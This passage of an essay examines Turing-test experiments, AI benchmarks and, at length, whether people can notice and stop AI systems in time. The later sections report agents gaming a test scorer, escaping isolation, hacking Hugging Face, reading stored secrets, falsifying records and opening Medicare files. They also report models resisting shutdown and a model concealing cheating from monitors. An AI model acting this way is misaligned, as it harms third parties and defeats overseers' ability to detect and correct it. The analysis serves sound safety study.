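Turing's test began as a game in which an examiner has to work out which of two typists is a man and which is a woman. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine does well if the examiner is wrong as often as when a man plays. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average examiner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, meaning that the machine would fool at least 30% of examiners. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that people often mistake this forecast for the pass mark.

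According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, examiners at the annual Loebner Prize competition correctly identified the machines every time in 2000.

Two years after the forecast, Turing discussed the subject on BBC radio with Max Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The script survives as Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952), *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. This is compatible with his earlier forecast, because an average person with five minutes is much easier to fool than a determined one with no limits. Turing could have expected machines to pass the easy version in 2000 and the hard one after 2052. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* instead treats the later date as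 his real prediction and the earlier one as a myth.

### Machines that pass for people

The best evidence on the easy version comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose results first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person.

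Earlier experiments often used a simpler game with one partner at a time. *Who are you?* describes the largest of these, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and guessed correctly only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. But a judge in that game can go wrong by assuming that most partners are human. When every round has one person and one machine, a judge who cannot tell them apart will mistake the machine for the person half the time.

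Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Some copies received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, and background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included two systems they expected to do worse: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's therapist program from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

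| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Machines therefore reached Turing's 30% about 25 years later than he predicted. His estimate of the machine's size was further off. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, but LLaMa's 405 billion adjustable numbers take up more than 6,000 billion at the usual 16 digits each. A smaller program might also pass, so LLaMa's size is only an upper limit on what the game requires.

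The 73% result is stranger than 50% would have been. Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have picked each half the time. These judges did respond to some difference, and reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. They had a mistaken idea of how people chat online, and the persona fit that idea better than real people did.

The results of the two weakest systems support the same conclusion. GPT-4o is vastly more capable than ELIZA, yet it did no better. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about writing style. They identified witnesses most accurately when they typed something bizarre, told the witness to ignore its instructions, or noticed that a witness did not know something any AI would know. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes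 in arithmetic to pass as human, but present systems have to hide how much they know about nearly everything.

The 1,023 five-minute games were short, with a median of eight messages. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. Judges picked GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped judges identify ELIZA but not the language models.

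The success may also have been due to the researchers who wrote the persona. Bergen told Dolan that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same instructions as human players and asking it to write its own prompt. They expected it to fail, because models have seen far less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person.

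With only 36 games, that experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The results from the 33 judges who reached a decision are consistent with a true success rate of about 34% to 69%. Other researchers have had different results. In a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, the model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

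These judges were students and volunteers who had not been trained to detect machines, so Turing's harder forecast is still unsettled. It may also be the wrong milestone, because a machine could fail an unrestricted test by being too quick or knowing too much. In 1950 Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from people.

### From the Logic Theorist to research problems

Logic is easier to score than conversation. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Jevons's machine had reached its conclusions by eliminating combinations, whereas the Logic Theorist had to find a route from the axioms to a given theorem. It usually worked backwards from the theorem, searching for axioms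 or theorems already proved that would lead to it.

One of the theorems is that if *p* implies its own opposite, then *p* is false. The program could start from the axiom

(A or A) implies A.

It put "not-*p*" in place of A, which gives

(not-*p* or not-*p*) implies not-*p*.

In *Principia*, "*p* implies *q*" is shorthand for "not-*p* or *q*". The part in brackets is therefore the same as "*p* implies not-*p*", and the theorem follows:

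(*p* implies not-*p*) implies not-*p*.

Each step of a proof is trivial, but it is hard to choose the right one from all those the rules allow. Peirce doubted that any machine could make this choice. The program used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible step, and according to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* it proved 38 of the first 51 theorems. The proofs were short, and logicians already knew the results. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Parts of that proof are too long for people to check by hand, but mathematicians planned the proof and the computer went through the cases.

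The comparable test today is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong systems.

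The two percentages come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the corrected tier has 43 problems, down from 50. These changes cannot explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

A Tier 4 problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the test measures whether a system can correctly answer a very hard question that a mathematician has already posed. It does not require the system to write a proof that would satisfy a referee or to decide which questions are worth asking. Hardly anyone alive could solve more than a few of the 43 problems, so on questions of this kind machines have clearly become as logical as people, and the limit that Lucas pointed to has not prevented this.

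### Unfamiliar games and long tasks

A system that succeeds in mathematics may still be poor at other tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring general ability. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

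*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, both from 3 September, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game.

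The standard score is the fair one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score seems at least as relevant to what machines can do, because people also work better with a notebook, and what they do with one still counts as their ability. The higher score does not show how much of the gain would carry over to other work. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual modern name for a thinking machine.

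Jobs can go on for weeks, much longer than a game, and METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure how well models handle longer work. The time horizon, which cheating made so hard to interpret for GPT-5.6 Sol, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", or two working days. GPT-4, released in 2023, managed about three and a half minutes. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure gives little indication of how much longer a task the model could complete.

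Half the time is also a low standard for an employee. Suppose that a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to go irreparably wrong in each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task alone then falls quickly as the task gets longer:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model finishes it alone |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 5 hours | 81% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours, a working week | 18% |
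| 160 hours, about a month | 0.1% |

Real failures are less regular than those in the table, and a model that notices its mistakes will do better. But the table shows how a machine can do most parts of a job and still be unable to complete the whole job alone. If a person divided the month's work into 20 parts of eight hours and took over whenever the machine failed at one, they would step in about six times and the work would get done.

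OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). METR's tasks have clear goals and a program to score them, whereas much of the difficulty of ordinary work is finding out what somebody wants. Agents were also uneven at research, where they did all the engineering for a paper but drew conclusions that the original authors rejected.

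### When experts expect the rest

Forecasts for a fully general machine are much later than these scores might suggest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, when they expected such a machine. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

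The panel's dates assume that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and its median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The year by which that expert thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050.

These experts may be too cautious. They answered before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, the benchmarks may be easier than the work they stand for, in which case the experts could still be right about the date even if they were wrong about the scores.

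The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Most professionals would fail this test in their own occupation, and no one could pass it in all of them. A machine could outperform nearly every accountant, lawyer and programmer and still not qualify because it was mediocre at diplomacy. An expert who predicts AGI in 2050 may therefore expect machines to take over much desk work long before then.

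## Whether people can understand and stop such machines in time

Wiener argued in his 1960 article that a machine does not have to be intelligent to act too fast for people to stop it. It may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it. People can still criticise the machine, but their criticism may have no effect until "long after it is relevant".

His simplest example was a driver who cannot react before the car hits a wall. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 40 metres away when it comes into view, the car hits it before the driver can brake, even if the brakes work.

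Wiener's argument amounts to a condition. When a machine goes wrong, people control it only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm.

Wiener thought people tend to forget the first two terms. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot feel where his legs are, so he falls over. In the same way, people may have a working switch and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Understanding also takes time. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned before finding the right spell if he had had to look it up in his master's library.

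Alarms help people notice a problem sooner, and backups or spending limits give them more time before the harm becomes irreversible. People can also save time by stopping the machine first and finding out afterwards what went wrong.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

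When Knight prepared new software for 1 August 2012, a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally set it running. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count without retesting the code, so it did not stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

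Knight could have prevented all of this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares piling up in one account but did not know why. The technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set the old code running on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

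They did not need to find the cause before disconnecting it. Suppose going offline for ten minutes would have cost Knight $500,000 in lost business, while ten more minutes of a real fault would have cost $100 million. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.5%. If fewer than one alarm in 200 is real, stopping for every one costs more than it saves, which is why people come to ignore alarms.

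A simple automatic limit would have stopped the trading sooner than any person could. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

Speed was enough to cause this loss. The program did not learn, had no aims and did not resist anyone, and engineers could understand it completely afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Within a year it had merged with another firm. But Samuel would have been right to blame people, because the SEC concluded that a second check of the servers could have prevented the episode.

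Like a fuse, an automatic limit can stop a harmful process without anyone knowing the cause. Such limits suit harm that can be measured by a number, such as the size of a debt. They are much less useful when each harmful step looks like ordinary work. For example, authorised programs routinely open confidential files, so a simple total of files opened would not reveal that an unauthorised program had opened one.

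### Who controls the switch

The simplest answer to worries about control is that people can turn a machine off. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, mainly defended the view that it is reasonable to call digital computers brains. He mentioned in passing "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. The main difficulty is that somebody has to recognise those moments.

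I. J. Good gave a different reason for doubt in a 1970 paper that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. An ultraintelligent machine could recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they should watch that of politicians. According to the abstract of Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he also wanted an association started to deal with the dangers.

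The machine in this story can keep people from switching it off through advice alone. Its first suggestions are sensible, since most people would want experienced and well-paid operators. Good's argument assumes that the machine has a reason to stay on, such as an instrumental goal, and that people follow its advice on who should supervise it. They could refuse, or let a regulator appoint inspectors with the power to stop the machine. The inspectors would still have to learn what the machine was doing, and much of their information might come from the machine.

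Operators could also end up reluctant to stop a machine without any scheming by the machine. Suppose a firm rewards operators for output. An operator who stops the machine at every doubtful alarm produces less than one who lets it run, so the firm promotes the one who lets it run. After some years, the people responsible for stopping the machine are the ones least inclined to do so.

Locking a machine in raises similar problems. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who could use the time to come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. The million is only an illustration, and it applies only to the speed of thinking. A fast-thinking machine would still have to wait for deliveries,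 other computers and people's decisions, and those delays would give its masters some more time to respond.

People also have to know whether turning the machine off has worked. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Anyone who wants to stop a copied program has to find every copy.

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down before they finished a task. Palisade saw this as a warning about machines that resist control. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade then tested models again with clearer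 instructions and found that some still interfered.

The two explanations partly overlap. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish, and the conflicting-instructions account explains the models' behavior the same way. To find evidence of a more general tendency toward self-preservation, researchers would have to test whether a model resists shutdown when it has no task left. The remedy depends on the explanation, since developers can quickly reword an unclear instruction but may need to retrain a model that ignores a clear one. In an emergency, though, people may not have time to word instructions carefully, so a shutdown command that works only when carefully worded would be unreliable.

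The models in these tests could not stop anyone from cutting the power from outside, so their behaviour does not show that people have lost the ability to force a shutdown. It is evidence about whether machines will cooperate with one, which is also the subject of the off-switch game.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger test of Wiener's condition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

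Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the attack for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the agents that started cheating had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

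The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The dates in the table come from that article and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

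| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that the agents had caused, take the affected system offline and repair it |
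| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of models |
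| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to identify its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. The speed of the machines does not explain most of the delay. OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong more than six weeks before the attack and had an alert two weeks before it. They could have stopped the tests at any time, but they did not understand what they were seeing. The people who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May.

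OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in two documents from the same day. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter article says they "should have".

Hugging Face noticed sooner, and had already cancelled the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack. For several days, then, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not switch off the machines behind it, while OpenAI could have switched them off but did not know about the attack. Wiener's condition assumes that whoever notices the harm can also act on it. When a machine affects other people's property, the left-hand side of the condition should also include the time they need to find the machine's owner.

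Stopping the agents also did not undo what they had done. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain a high level of access. The same day, agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring had set off the investigation, so agents able to silence that monitoring could have greatly delayed the investigation.

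### From June to September

In another case the machine did very little, but people took months to find out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

At least six weeks of that time passed before OpenAI knew anything. Nothing crashed and nobody lost money, so there was no obvious reason to look. People caused the rest of the delay. After OpenAI found out, it took at least ten days to tell the government. During those days the government could not protect anyone because it did not know there was a problem.

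Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's incidents went back to April.

### Reading what machines write

Wiener wrote that people's understanding of their machines should improve as fast as the machines' performance. One way to understand an AI system is to read what it writes, but people can no longer keep up. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents attacking Hugging Face sent each other almost ten messages or files a minute, day and night. If each took 30 seconds to read, five people would have had to read without a break to follow the conversation as it happened.

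Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues had too much to read. Their roughly 1,300 records of individual agents at work were all extremely long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had falsified some entries. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes these falsifications as easily noticed tests and says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, investigators who rely on a machine's own records need to be sure that the machine cannot change them.

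The same gap has opened in ordinary programming, where AI systems write code faster than people can review it. He and colleagues wrote about this problem in July 2026, and Anthropic's staff have encountered it with Claude. The delay grows over time. Suppose a system writes 10,000 lines a day and reviewers can read 2,000. They finish day 1's lines on day 5, but they don't finish day 100's until day 500. Eventually the delay will be longer than the harm takes to become irreversible, however long that is.

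Reviewers could check a random fifth of the code instead of trying to read all of it. This works well for catching mistakes the system tends to repeat. If it makes the same kind of mistake in ten separate places, reviewers have an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. But they have an 80% chance of missing a single disastrous line.

Using other AI systems as reviewers solves the problem of having too much work for people to check. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, independently of each other, only one in a hundred gets past both. But one in ten still gets through if they miss the same faults, and systems trained on similar text in similar ways probably have many of these in common.

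People can control a machine without reading all of its work. Few employers read everything their staff write. They test the results, limit what each person can spend or sign, and look closely when something seems wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of supervision in mind for machines. It works for staff because they make mistakes at a human pace and because most of them would object to taking part in a crime. Some of the agents also objected. One said the attack was "clearly unethical" and would not join. Another recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

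### How much comfort to take from the containment

People who expect machines to stay under control can fairly point to how these cases ended. Knight's staff stopped the trading. OpenAI shut down the models responsible and says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. The agents copied some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Nobody can undo that, but it was little harm for an attack by 700 agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

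The causes were also ordinary. Staff did not read their e-mails, teams did not tell each other what they had seen, and the people on call made a poor judgment. Organisations know how to reduce all of these failures. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore no longer have to understand what is happening before they stop it. The company's quick halt to training in September suggests it has also become more willing to stop.

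OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring reads the notes that agents write to themselves as they work, and several agents had written explicitly that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI was already using such monitoring elsewhere, but not on these tests. Safeguards like those it gives customers might also have helped. In a later test, OpenAI's standard instructions and software made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems. However, if people ran 100 times as many agents, a 100-fold reduction in the rate would leave the number of incidents unchanged.

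The claim about monitoring is plausible, but OpenAI tested it after the event, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight. No outsider has confirmed the claim, because the agreement for METR's review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

If the claim is right, agents could carry out the same attack up to 48 times as fast and staff following the new rule could still pause them before the break-in, because a day's warning is 48 times as long as the 30 minutes staff have to respond. That margin is useful against attacks that take days to prepare, but at Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million. OpenAI eventually wants automatic procedures to shut down the worst cases, which would be faster but would make people depend on one set of machines to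 judge another.

Wiener's side can fairly reply that OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not yet know about it. Wijk and colleagues found that the activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's response may also have helped. The damage was small partly because the agents were trying to pass a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim would have had a week before anyone at OpenAI connected them with the attack.

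Everyone in this argument also relies on incidents that somebody discovered. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn about the Medicare files, so there may well be other cases that nobody has found. Counting only discovered cases makes people look better at noticing incidents than they are.

One of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). That seems too pessimistic if it means that later machines will give no sign at all, since a break-in usually leaves traces on the victim's side, as this one did at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's best early warning comes from agents writing down what they are about to do. A model that learned in training to hide its cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done, could also leave its plans out of its notes, and the monitoring system would then detect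 nothing until the damage had begun.
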